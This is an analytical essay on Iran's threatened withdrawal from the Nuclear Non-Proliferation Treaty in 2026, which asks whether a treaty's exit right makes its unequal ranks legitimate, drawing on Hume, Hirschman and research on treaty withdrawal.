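On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says Iran had refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites or to update its reports on nuclear material. It dates the Board's finding of non-compliance to June 2026, whereas The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* gives 12 June 2025. These may be two separate findings, since the 2025 one concerned undeclared sites and the one the Arms Control Association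 describes concerns access after the strikes.

Iranian lawmakers submitted a renewed NPT withdrawal bill to parliament's Presiding Board, state television reported on 20 September (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). By the end of October, a member of the national security committee had counted ten withdrawal proposals (UA.News, *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*).

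The Security Council met on 27 October to discuss the IAEA's referral of Iran. Russia and China opposed holding the meeting, but they could not veto a procedural vote and lost 11 to 2, with two abstentions. The count comes from *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026), a report in the hardline Iranian newspaper Kayhan that cites the state news agency.

On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, said that examining a possible withdrawal had become unavoidable. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026) notes that until then the idea had circulated mainly in parliament. The Assembly, which had elected Khamenei's son Mojtaba in March to succeed him, asked for a review but did not call for Iran to leave.

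Baghaei said on 23 November that the Foreign Ministry had received no decision to withdraw, and that Iran was still a party and fulfilling its obligations, according to *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*, by the Russian state agency TASS. The IAEA's findings contradict the last claim.

Parliament seems ready to back withdrawal from the NPT. The chair of its national security committee says that a bill is ready and could pass very quickly once the leadership decides, according to *انتقاد از عملکرد آژانس به جامعه علمی رسید* in the hardline paper Javan Online. Former foreign minister Manuchehr Mottaki claims that all 290 members would support leaving if the Supreme Leader agreed (Khatiri, 2026, *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*). Parliament has also registered a bill for "automatic" withdrawal. Even if it became law, Iran would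 still have to give the other parties three months' notice.

### Are attacks on safeguarded sites extraordinary events?

Joyner in 2012 and Evans in 2021 both examined a possible Iranian withdrawal, before these attacks. An armed attack on nuclear facilities gives Iran a much better argument for leaving than the sanctions Joyner lists among Iran's complaints. If Joyner is right that Article X.1 is self-judging, Iran only has to decide sincerely that the attacks meet the article's conditions. The attacks also seem to pass the stricter tests Evans discusses, since they have already happened and threaten Iran's security as well as its economy.

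Bombing a state's declared nuclear sites interferes with both its safeguards and its right to peaceful nuclear energy under the NPT. In 1981, after Israel destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq, the Security Council called the attack a serious threat to the entire safeguards regime. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told its Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the agency's statute.

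North Korea had complained of American threats but had not been attacked, whereas Iran can point to two bombing campaigns and the killing of its head of state. The attackers were the United States, which is a nuclear-weapon state and a depositary of the treaty, and Israel, which has nuclear weapons and never joined. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in September that American and Israeli actions "allow us to withdraw", according to *Iran says US, Israeli actions could justify withdrawal from NPT* (2026), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Press TV, part of Iranian state television, makes a similar case in *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), attributing the calls for withdrawal to a loss of confidence in safeguards after the attacks.

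The first argument against Iran is that it was already in breach when the events it would cite took place. The IAEA's finding of non-compliance came a day before the first strikes and covered several years. But the objection that a state should not profit from its own wrongdoing is weaker here than against North Korea. North Korea cited inspection demands that its own breach had provoked, while Iran would cite a war, and a finding of non-compliance does not authorise anyone to use force. Baghaei accuses the governments that voted for the finding of preparing the ground for Israel's attack.

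The NPT contains no promise not to attack nuclear facilities, but Article X.1 does not require a treaty violation before a state can withdraw. Gromyko had refused such a requirement in 1963.

Iran's delay might also weaken its case, since remaining a party seventeen months after the first strikes suggests that it did not think they had jeopardized its supreme interests. But the clause has no deadline, because Gromyko also refused the time limit that Harriman wanted, and the fighting had not ended by November 2026.

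Iran's bargaining could do more damage to its case for withdrawal. In an interview reported by Xinhua, China's state news agency, Rezaei said the decision to withdraw would depend on American behaviour. He also listed Iran's terms for ending the war, including the release of frozen assets and the end of a naval blockade (Global Times, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on US behavior*, 2026). If Iran left after failing to recover its money, other governments could reasonably call the attacks a pretext. To avoid this, Iran would have to base its withdrawal notice on the attacks and the danger of further attacks.

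If Iran cited the attacks and gave the full three months' notice, its withdrawal would probably be valid on both the self-judging and the real-grounds readings. But it might gain little legal freedom by leaving. From 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, and if snapback was lawful, those orders bind it again as a UN member, even outside the NPT. Iran says they do not. In June 2026 it told the Council that Resolution 2231, which had endorsed the 2015 deal, expired with all its provisions on 18 October 2025, according to *Iran objects UN report on Res. 2231 as SC mandate expired*, from the Iranian agency Mehr News.

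### Has the threat won any concessions?

Iran's threat to leave has twice failed to stop other governments from acting against it. Parliament was preparing a withdrawal law in June 2025, and the European governments still triggered snapback later that year. In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, more than five months after lawmakers had filed the fast-track bill. Nobody can observe what these governments would have done without the threat, and it may have made them more cautious in ways that are not public.

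On 18 June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war that gave them 60 days to reach a final agreement, but they did not reach one in that time. In September, according to Antena 3's *Iranul plănuiește retragerea din tratatul care interzice producerea de noi arme nucleare*, Axios reported that President Trump was ready to ease sanctions and release frozen assets in return for clear steps on Iran's nuclear programme. Neither account mentions Iran's threat to leave the NPT as a reason for the negotiations, and the war and the nuclear programme are enough to explain American interest in a deal.

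Iran's main leverage seems to be the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. On 4 December Rezaei said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, including an end to the war, compensation and the lifting of sanctions. According to Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz* (2026), Iran offered in return to reopen the strait within 48 hours, but the reported offer contains no promise to stay in the NPT.

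Iranian officials have presented the threat inconsistently. In October a reporter asked Baghaei whether the ministry would use the bill as diplomatic leverage against pressure from the IAEA. He replied that the debate was very serious and that Iran was a member "for now", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026). Iran has also made such threats for eight years without giving notice of withdrawal, which makes each new one less convincing. The Assembly of Experts' statement may have restored some credibility because the Assembly elected the Supreme Leader.

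### Delay, scrutiny and the danger of attack

Iran has delayed inspection of the bombed sites, but it did so by refusing access while remaining a party to the NPT. It told the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian says Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Trump has also postponed a decision on further military action until January, but when a reporter asked why, he spoke of Iran's economic distress, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January*.

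Iran now faces more political scrutiny and less inspection. The September referral was the first in twenty years, and the official reason was inspectors' lack of access, not the withdrawal bills. Before the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the roughly 90 per cent needed for a bomb. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify what happened to it, as NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* explains. A threat to leave the NPT is more alarming when inspectors cannot find the stockpile, though this does not prove that Iran has diverted the uranium to weapons.

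Some Iranians warn that leaving would invite another attack. Hossein Mousavian, a former diplomat, argues that if Iran left in order to build a bomb, it could become more vulnerable before it had a credible deterrent. Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است* summarizes his article, in which he says Iran should stay, although he thinks the treaty's double standards are real. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, says that withdrawal could look like a move towards nuclear weapons and help other countries act against Iran.

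These are predictions, and there is no public evidence that the exit threat caused either war. Israel began the first war before Iran's Foreign Ministry confirmed the withdrawal bill, and Israel said that Iran was close to a nuclear weapon. But the warnings are plausible because, after a formal notice, the United States and Israel would know when Iran's treaty obligations would end and would have three months to attack before then. Trump was already asking in October whether to make a deal with Iran or "finish them off".

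Iran might also lose some of the protection it gets from Russia and China. Both voted against the referral, and they blocked the renewal of a UN panel that monitored sanctions on Iran. But the Kremlin calls the NPT a cornerstone of non-proliferation and says it has no interest in Iran leaving, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Багаи*. Russia might still veto sanctions if Iran withdrew, as China protected North Korea in 2003, but it would be defending a state that had ignored its advice.

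By staying, Iran can keep claiming a treaty right to peaceful nuclear technology. Rezaei boasted in October that every party has "22 rights" under the NPT and that Iran would demand them as long as it remained a member. The Paydari Front, a hardline faction, had called for withdrawal a week earlier. Khatiri reports that the faction cited the recent wars as proof that Iran needs nuclear weapons and objected to the treaty's division of states into haves and have-nots. The United States could meet all seven of Iran's conditions for reopening the strait without addressing that objection.

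## Does a right to leave make an unequal treaty legitimate?

Iran's Paydari Front objects to the NPT because it divides states into nuclear haves and have-nots. One answer is that Iran agreed to this division when it joined and may leave if it no longer agrees. If that answer is sound, it applies to every other non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, and the right to leave both protects these states in an emergency and makes their lower rank a choice.

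The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two senses of "legitimate" in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. The normative sense is the one that matters for the NPT's ranks. Buchanan and Keohane also separate legitimacy from justice. They argue that an institution can fall well short of justice and still deserve support, because progress towards justice itself needs working institutions. So the ranks might be unfair without making the treaty illegitimate.

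### The argument from consent

The case for the right to leave as a source of legitimacy can be set out in steps:

1. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it.
2. A state that knows it may leave a treaty, and stays, renews its consent.
3. Article X.1 lets every party leave the NPT.
4. So every non-nuclear-weapon state that stays renews its consent to the treaty, including its own lower rank.
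5. Nobody imposes an inequality on a state that consents to it.
6. So the non-nuclear-weapon states have accepted the NPT's inequality, and nobody has imposed it on them.

Premise 1 is orthodox law, and the moral argument depends mostly on Premise 2. Ratification binds a state for as long as the treaty lasts, but it may be weak evidence of what the state accepts decades later. Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 under the Shah, and a revolution overthrew him in 1979. The present government did not ratify the treaty, and it would be odd to say that it accepts the treaty's ranks because a deposed monarch did. But if every Iranian government since 1979 could have left, remaining in the treaty is partly their choice.

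Premise 3 is less secure than it looks, because Article X.1 does not let a state leave at will. Even on the self-judging reading, a state must sincerely decide that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A government that has merely thought the treaty unfair for thirty years cannot honestly claim that. Its staying may show only that it has had no emergency. By contrast, a party may leave the Paris Agreement on climate change on a year's notice without giving a reason.

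Governments have tolerated very loose reasons for leaving treaties, such as those the United States gave for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, so in practice a state can probably leave when it likes. But a state whose real grievance is its lower rank under the treaty would have to present that grievance as an emergency before it could withhold its consent.

### Does the possibility of exit make complaints heard?

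*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives a different reason to value exit. People who are unhappy with a firm, a party or a state can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Hirschman argued that complaints work better when the people in charge know that the complainers could leave, even if nobody says so. On this view, a non-nuclear-weapon state that protests about slow disarmament gets a better hearing because it could leave the treaty. The right to leave would then help the lower rank to change the treaty, whereas in the consent argument it only shows that the lower rank accepts the treaty as it is.

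Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's state railway kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost its most demanding critics, and the lost revenue hardly mattered because the government covered its deficits. Exit disciplines an organisation only if the people who run it suffer when members leave. The five nuclear-weapon states would suffer if a country able to build a bomb left the NPT, but they would barely notice if a country without that ability did.

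Research on international organisations suggests the same. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, three to four a year, and report that governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. They interpret withdrawal mainly as a last-resort attempt to bargain for change. In 2018, for instance, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets rules for international mail. It negotiated lower costs for itself and cancelled the threat before the waiting period ended. President Trump's threat to leave NATO that year led allies to speed up promised increases in military spending.

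Both examples concern the most powerful member of the organisation, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas add that exit alone rarely brings deep reform. Their count covers treaty-based bodies with a secretariat and regular meetings. The NPT has no secretariat of its own, so their results are only a rough guide to it. But Iran's experience is consistent with their results, since eight years of threats to leave have won it no visible concession. Hirschman's mechanism seems to be real but to work mostly for states that the other members badly need.

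### Hume's passenger

Some of David Hume's contemporaries held that a subject who goes on living in a country tacitly accepts its government, since he could move away. Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and would drown if he jumped off. Staying aboard doesn't show that the man accepts the authority of the ship's master. Hume thought that staying implies consent only where a person believes that the matter depends on his choice.

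If he is right, premise 2 fails for any state that cannot afford to leave. How much it fails depends on the exit cost, which is everything a state loses by leaving, including penalties that others impose. Let M be what membership is worth to a state, O what life outside the treaty would be worth before any exit cost, and C the exit cost. The state stays whenever

M ≥ O − C.

Suppose a state values membership in a treaty at 10 and being outside it at 14. If the process of leaving would involve a loss of 1, the state leaves. If the loss would be 6, it stays, although it would rather be out, and an observer cannot distinguish it from a state that values membership at 20. Staying shows only that any preference for being outside is no greater than the loss from leaving. It is therefore good evidence of consent when that loss is close to zero, but no evidence when leaving would ruin the state.

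Hume's passenger never chose to board the ship, and he dies if he leaves it. Most parties to the NPT chose to join, because they ratified a published text that set out both its members' unequal ranks and their right to leave. They are closer to another of Hume's examples, a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing the ruler and the laws to which he must submit. Hume thought this was the "truest tacit consent".

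But the foreigner knows the terms in advance, whereas the terms of leaving the NPT changed after states had joined. A state that joined in 1970 could read Article X.1, but it could not foresee that the Security Council would one day demand that a departed member return, or recommend that exporters reserve a right to recall their supplies. It is like a settler who came freely and later finds guards at the port. The longer such obstacles to leaving remain, the less a state's continued membership shows about whether it approves of the treaty.

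The kind of cost matters as well as its size. A state that left the NPT might face several:

- It might lose benefits of membership, such as fuel and equipment that exporters sell only to states with all their nuclear material under safeguards.
- Other governments might trust it less. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, expect this to make cooperation harder for states that withdraw from international organisations.
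- Its neighbours might arm themselves in response.
- Other states might punish it with sanctions, or attack it.

The loss of benefits usually weakens the consent argument least. Someone who stays in a club for its swimming pool has still chosen to stay. Buchanan and Keohane take a stricter view, arguing that a weak democracy's participation in the World Trade Organization is "hardly voluntary" because staying out would cost it so much, even though nobody would be punishing it. Their point seems right where an institution controls access to something a state cannot do without, which is true of world trade for nearly every country but of reactor fuel for only a few.

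Some benefits of membership are harder to distinguish from penalties for leaving. Handl quotes the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon states that belong to the NPT and comply with their non-proliferation obligations. A state that left would lose this protection. The promise is formally a benefit of membership, but it offers relief from a threat that only a nuclear-armed state can make, so withdrawing it works much like a penalty that the nuclear-armed states impose for leaving.

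There is no precise point at which a party to the NPT becomes comparable to Hume's passenger, but a reasonable threshold is when leaving would endanger the state's survival or its people's basic needs, mainly because other states would punish it. A country with no nuclear industry and no wish for a bomb is far below this threshold. Iran is much closer to it in late 2026, since some of its own politicians warn that a notice of withdrawal would bring another attack. But Iran was bombed twice while it was a member, so only the additional danger from leaving counts toward the threshold.

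The fact that only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal from the NPT does not show that other members are coerced into staying. States seldom leave any international organisation, including many they could leave without punishment, and about half of those that do leave later return. One would expect near-universal membership whether the non-nuclear-weapon states were content or trapped.

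### What the right is worth to each rank

Article X.1 gives the United States and Malawi the same right in the same words. The right is worth very different amounts to them.

A nuclear-weapon state would gain little legal freedom by leaving, because the treaty already lets it keep its weapons. It could then give nuclear weapons to an ally, which Article I forbids, and it would no longer have a duty to the other parties under Article VI to negotiate on disarmament. A non-nuclear-weapon state would gain the freedom to build nuclear weapons, by far the largest freedom that any party gives up under the treaty. But it can use that freedom only if it has the technology, and it would face most of the disadvantages of leaving just described. Handl cites an estimate that in 2010 at least 49 states, about a quarter of the world's total, had the knowledge and technical capacity to build nuclear weapons.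 Most of the others could not build them even if leaving made it legal.

The right to leave also gives some states more leverage than others. A draft paper by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, finds that a single member's departure can have little effect on an organisation's survival, while a regional hegemon's departure can stimulate reform. Under the NPT, the states whose exit others fear most are those best able to build a bomb, as Italy and West Germany showed in the 1960s when they won concessions over the treaty's duration. A country that has never shown interest in nuclear weapons has the least leverage from threatening to leave, even though its record puts it in the best position to complain about disarmament.

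This objection does less harm to the consent argument than it seems to, because premise 2 requires only that the right be worth something to the state that holds it. The same right is often worth more to some holders than to others. Any employee may resign, for example, and that right is worth more to an employee with savings, but a poorer employee may still have consented to the job. The inequality does more damage to Hirschman's argument, which needs the lower rank to have leverage over the upper one.

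### Why the lost renewal date matters

Until 1995, the states without nuclear weapons had another form of leverage, because the nuclear-weapon states needed a majority of the parties to support extending the NPT beyond its first term.

A right to leave is a poor substitute for a renewal date because it requires the dissatisfied states to act, rather than the states that want to keep the treaty. When a treaty is about to expire, its supporters must win over the doubters, who can hold out for better terms without leaving. If the treaty lasts indefinitely, a doubter remains bound unless it acts. To object effectively, it must leave, cite a reason that amounts to an emergency, and face the consequences alone. A hundred dissatisfied states could have bargained together over a renewal in 2020, but it is hard to imagine that many giving notice together under Article X.1.

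Buchanan and Keohane mention a version of the consent theory that would address this problem. It would require states to reaffirm their consent periodically, since they have a legitimate interest in checking whether an institution is performing as it should. In a footnote, they suggest that states might do this by reaffirming the treaty that created the institution. The parties to the NPT did this once and have not done it since.

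One reply is that the non-nuclear-weapon states chose to give up their renewal date. They were the great majority of the parties in 1995, and the treaty could not have been extended without their support. In return they obtained a set of agreed principles on disarmament and nuclear trade, along with the resolution on the Middle East. So they, or at least most of them, accepted the indefinite term, but this does not show that they still accept it. A single decision in 1995 is no better evidence of continuing consent than a single ratification in 1970, and the right to leave was supposed to supply that evidence. After 1995 the consent argument therefore has to rest almost entirely on the right to withdraw under Article X.1, which the consequences of leaving make hard to use.

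### Should leaving be cheap?

Perhaps some treaties ought to be hard to leave, although so far this has counted against them. Suppose that several neighbours agree not to store explosives in their houses, and one of them withdraws and starts to fill his cellar with them. The others may cut off his supplies and call the police. He cannot complain that they have made it too hard to leave, because he had a duty not to endanger them even before the agreement. If building nuclear weapons endangers other people in a similar way, a state cannot justly complain about sanctions for leaving the NPT to build them, or about the threat of sanctions that keeps it in the treaty.

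This is the best defence of penalties for leaving. I don't think Hume's passenger, who can leave the ship only by drowning, is a good objection to it, because a state can decide against a bomb without comparable harm. One limit of the defence concerns timing. The danger comes from the weapons, so states should be penalised for building them, or clearly preparing to, and not for withdrawing. A state that left the NPT but let inspectors stay would have done nothing to deserve a penalty.

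A larger difficulty is that this argument applies to the five nuclear-weapon states too. If states have a duty not to hold nuclear weapons because the weapons endanger others, every state has that duty, and the argument supports a treaty with the same rules for all. A defender can say that each additional nuclear-armed state makes war or accident more likely, that the five will not disarm immediately, and that stopping the number from rising is better than doing nothing. That is a respectable argument for tolerating unequal rules for a time, but it depends on the five making real efforts to disarm, since otherwise the inequality becomes permanent.

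The argument from danger also undercuts the argument from consent. If the treaty is legitimate because states are free to leave, leaving should be easy. But if its legitimacy comes from preventing harm, a state that leaves to build a bomb should face serious consequences, and its consent hardly matters. A government can apply the first view to a country that wants to leave peacefully and the second to one that wants a bomb. It cannot, however, deter exit with threats and then cite the absence of exits as proof that everyone agrees.

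### Legitimacy without free consent

Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that an institution is legitimate simply because states created it by lawful consent. They argue that many governments are illegitimate because they abuse their own citizens, and that such governments have "no legitimacy to transfer" when they consent. On this view, neither North Korea's accession in 1985 nor its later departure affected the NPT's legitimacy.

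Buchanan and Keohane also don't think every state must consent to an institution for it to be legitimate, because that requirement would let tyrannies veto valuable institutions. Some people defend the requirement as a protection for weak states. Buchanan and Keohane reply that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from the dominance of powerful states within them. By this reasoning, a non-nuclear-weapon state might be safer under the NPT, despite its unequal terms, than in a world where no rule restrained anyone.

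The consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights counts for more. Buchanan and Keohane treat an institution as presumptively illegitimate if it lacks the ongoing consent of such states. Even that consent is not enough, partly because weak democracies may have no real alternative and partly because democracies tend to neglect people outside their borders. So they add three criteria:

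- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must do better than the feasible alternatives.
- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must broadly match the goals and procedures it professes.

They also want outsiders to be able to question an institution's goals and get them revised. They wrote with bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind, and the NPT is a treaty with no governing body, so the standard has to be adapted somewhat. The NPT does best on comparative benefit if, as most specialists believe, more states would have nuclear weapons without it. Its weakest point is integrity. Handl writes that critics have consistently accused the nuclear-weapon states of meeting their disarmament duty only partly or not at all, and notes that all five were modernising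 their arsenals in the 2000s. The NPT also does badly on revising its goals, because each of the five can block any amendment.

Other philosophers go further in separating legitimacy from consent. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if states did not agree to them under free and fair conditions. If so, the NPT could be legitimate even though many of its members could not easily leave. The right to leave would then be one consideration among several rather than the reason the treaty's unequal ranks are acceptable.

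### A test for the right to leave

The right to leave can still give an unequal treaty some of the legitimacy described in the consent argument, if the right meets four conditions. Each condition comes from an objection above.

- **Known.** States understand that they may leave and roughly what will happen if they do. Hume's point about belief in one's own choice requires this.
- **Affordable.** Leaving does not threaten a state's survival or its people's basic needs, apart from costs that other states impose to protect themselves from a danger the leaver creates.
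- **Equally conditioned.** Both ranks face the same requirements for leaving, and the same people do not write the rules, judge the exit and enjoy exemption from the consequences.
- **Able to prompt reform.** A serious threat to leave, or a series of departures, gives the upper rank a reason to reconsider the terms.

If a state knows it can leave and could bear the consequences, its staying is fair evidence that it prefers the treaty to no treaty. It may still object to its lower rank, just as a tenant may prefer a bad lease to homelessness without endorsing the lease. Before treating membership as acceptance of that rank, one would also want the same exit conditions to apply to every member and exit to be able to prompt reform, because only then could the state have objected to the ranks with some hope of changing them.

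### An ordinary non-nuclear-weapon state

A democracy with two power reactors, imported fuel and no wish for a bomb would know from Article X.1 that it may leave the NPT. It would know much less about what would follow, because the parties have never agreed on the consequences of withdrawal and the Security Council decides case by case.

The state could probably bear the consequences of leaving. It could keep its fuel supply by accepting inspection of all its nuclear material under a separate agreement with the IAEA, as Brazil did from 1994, four years before it joined the NPT. Other governments would be suspicious and might delay contracts, but they would find it hard to justify sanctions against a country that kept its inspectors. Its main difficulty would be stating its reasons honestly, because it has no emergency to report.

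This state does not face the same conditions on exit as the five nuclear-weapon states. The notice period is the same for everyone, but the state would have to explain itself to a Security Council in which each of the five can veto measures against itself. Its departure would also prompt little reform, though the five would regret the precedent. The test therefore gives a mixed result. By staying, the state shows fairly convincingly that it prefers the NPT to being outside it, but shows very little about whether it accepts the treaty's unequal ranks. Most members are probably in this position, and many of them defend the treaty and complain about Article VI in the same speech.

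### North Korea

North Korea knew it had a right to leave the NPT and used it, so it was not bound to the treaty unknowingly, even if the Soviet Union had pressured it to join in 1985.

North Korea's exit also drew a milder response than later events suggest. Foreign Policy In Focus, an American foreign-policy publication, observed in an analysis written before the 2005 Review Conference that the country had left the NPT without suffering meaningful sanctions, partly because other governments had few workable options. The Security Council imposed its sanctions after the nuclear test of 2006. By the argument from danger, this was roughly the right order, since the heavy penalties followed the test and not the withdrawal. But much of the burden has fallen on the population, which had no say in joining, leaving or testing, and we miss this if we consider only what the state can withstand.

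North Korea did no better than the ordinary state at securing equal conditions. Its 1993 notice of withdrawal led to the Agreed Framework, but that was a private bargain, and no other non-nuclear-weapon state gained anything from it. Foreign Policy In Focus warned that if North Korea won special inducements to return to compliance, other states might resist compliance in the hope of similar concessions. Hirschman expected the threat of exit to improve an organisation for its members, but this threat improved the offer only to North Korea, which had broken the rules.

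### India and the 2008 exemption

India never joined the NPT, but the test can still apply to its refusal to join. India knew what it was refusing when it abstained on the treaty in 1968.

Staying out of the NPT caused India hardship at first. The main nuclear exporters responded to India's first nuclear test, in 1974, by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and from 1992 the group generally refused nuclear sales to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not have safeguards on all its nuclear material. India could not accept that condition and keep its weapons programme. It ran short of uranium and foreign technology, but it was large enough to withstand the shortages, and it tested again in 1998.

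On 6 September 2008 the group exempted India from the condition, after the United States pressed for the change. India promised to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, to put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and the freedom to make more. Supporters, including ElBaradei, argued that the deal would bring more Indian reactors under inspection. That was a gain, because without the deal India would have had the same weapons and fewer inspections.

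The exemption was not offered on equal terms, since Pakistan, which is in the same legal position, received nothing similar. Handl quotes its foreign minister, in a 2006 press report on the proposed Indian deal, as calling nuclear weapons "the currency of power". The exemption also left the rules unchanged for every other state. Article IX.3 still uses the 1967 cutoff to determine which states count as nuclear-weapon states, and the 2010 Review Conference again called on India to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state "promptly and without any conditions".

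The exemption changed the value of the bargain for the treaty's non-nuclear members. They had given up nuclear weapons partly in exchange for access to nuclear technology, and India now had much of that access without giving up anything comparable. When the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they also adopted the principle that new nuclear supplies should go only to states with safeguards on all their nuclear material and a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. The exemption conflicted with that principle because India met neither condition. The 45 members of the suppliers' group granted the exemption in 2008, and most NPT parties had no vote.

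If the treaty had still come up for renewal, the other parties could have made the exemption an issue. Instead, they could formally withdraw their consent only by leaving, and none of them did. According to premise 2, they all accepted the exemption by staying. It is more likely that they stayed because leaving would have harmed each of them far more than the exemption did.

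## Does a right to leave weaken the treaty for those who stay?

A non-nuclear-weapon state gives up the bomb partly because its neighbours have done the same. Their promise is worth less if any of them may leave the NPT on three months' notice. But some might never have joined without a right to leave, and a neighbour that never joins has no duty to admit inspectors or warn anyone of its plans.

### The trade-off between joining and leaving

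The harm comes mainly through technology. A party may buy reactors, train engineers and learn to enrich uranium under the treaty, and then leave and keep all of it. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) describes the more general problem that states that would like to cooperate put less into an agreement if they fear their partners will soon quit. Under the NPT, a government with that fear might build an enrichment plant it does not need for electricity, which would then worry its own neighbours.

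An exit clause helps earlier, when governments decide whether to sign. Helfer compares it to an insurance policy, because no government can be sure how a treaty will turn out. On this argument, the option to leave attracts more members and lets negotiators write broader or stricter duties. Italy and West Germany fit the argument, since both wanted a way out before they would accept the NPT. But Article X.1, the withdrawal clause, was only one of several concessions to them, so nobody can say whether they would have stayed outside without it.

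Helfer thinks negotiators should look for withdrawal conditions that deter opportunists without scaring off other states. If the conditions are too strict, states may refuse to sign, or may sign and then break the treaty when compliance becomes burdensome. He also points out that strict conditions can discourage governments that are not serious about complying from joining. That may suit a treaty among like-minded states, but it would be a poor policy for the NPT, whose members most want inspectors in the countries they distrust.

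Omitting an exit clause does not reliably keep states in a treaty. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, although neither organisation's founding treaty had an exit clause. Helfer reports that they all came back within a few years. The organisations then treated the absence as a pause in participation, and returning states often paid part of the dues they had missed. The NPT parties left room for North Korea to return in a similar way when they put its nameplate aside in 2005. But its return is much harder to arrange because it built nuclear weapons, whereas a state absent from the World Health Organization mostly misses meetings.

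### What have researchers measured?

Helfer also compiled what seems to have been the first comprehensive count of withdrawals. Using records from the UN and other treaty offices, he found 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average. But only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent, had ever lost a party this way. The share was higher, at 14 per cent, for treaties from the first five years after the war, perhaps because some had gone out of date.

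We can learn little about arms control from these figures. Many of the withdrawals were routine, such as a state leaving an old shipping or labour convention when it joined the replacement, and the records rarely include a state's motive. Helfer also left out treaties without an exit clause, so his data cannot show whether a clause brings in more members, and that half of the trade-off rests on his reasoning.

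Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) examined 86 international agreements, 24 of them environmental, and found that notice periods for withdrawal tend to be longer where there are enforcement problems, meaning that each party would gain by breaking the rules while the others kept them. Koremenos's later book, *The Continent of International Law* (2016), treats such details as ways for states to stop a withdrawal clause from wrecking the cooperation they have achieved.

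The NPT does not fit this pattern. Its members have an obvious enforcement problem, since a state that secretly built the only bomb in its region would gain a great deal, yet the treaty requires only three months' notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) places four months at the 28th percentile of the same 86 agreements, so roughly seven in ten require more than four months. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez 2016) gives twelve months as the general default where states may leave a treaty that sets no notice period.

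The drafters may have accepted a notice period of only three months because they relied on other restraints, such as the supreme-interests condition and the duty to give reasons. Helfer notes that most treaties don't require a state to explain why it is leaving, and that arms control treaties are the main exception. But the negotiators copied the three-month period from the test ban treaty, which suggests they gave its length less thought than this explanation implies.

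States often copy withdrawal clauses from earlier treaties. In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) used data on 619 environmental treaties and found that states were more likely to sign a new treaty if they had already signed others with the same type of withdrawal clause. They suggest this is because the same officials advise on many treaties and come to prefer the clauses they know.

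They also found that states were more likely to sign treaties with relatively long notice periods, although few treaties had them. A longer wait makes an exit clause less useful as insurance for the state that holds it, but it also binds every other member. A government deciding whether to join can value its own freedom to leave and still want its neighbours to leave slowly.

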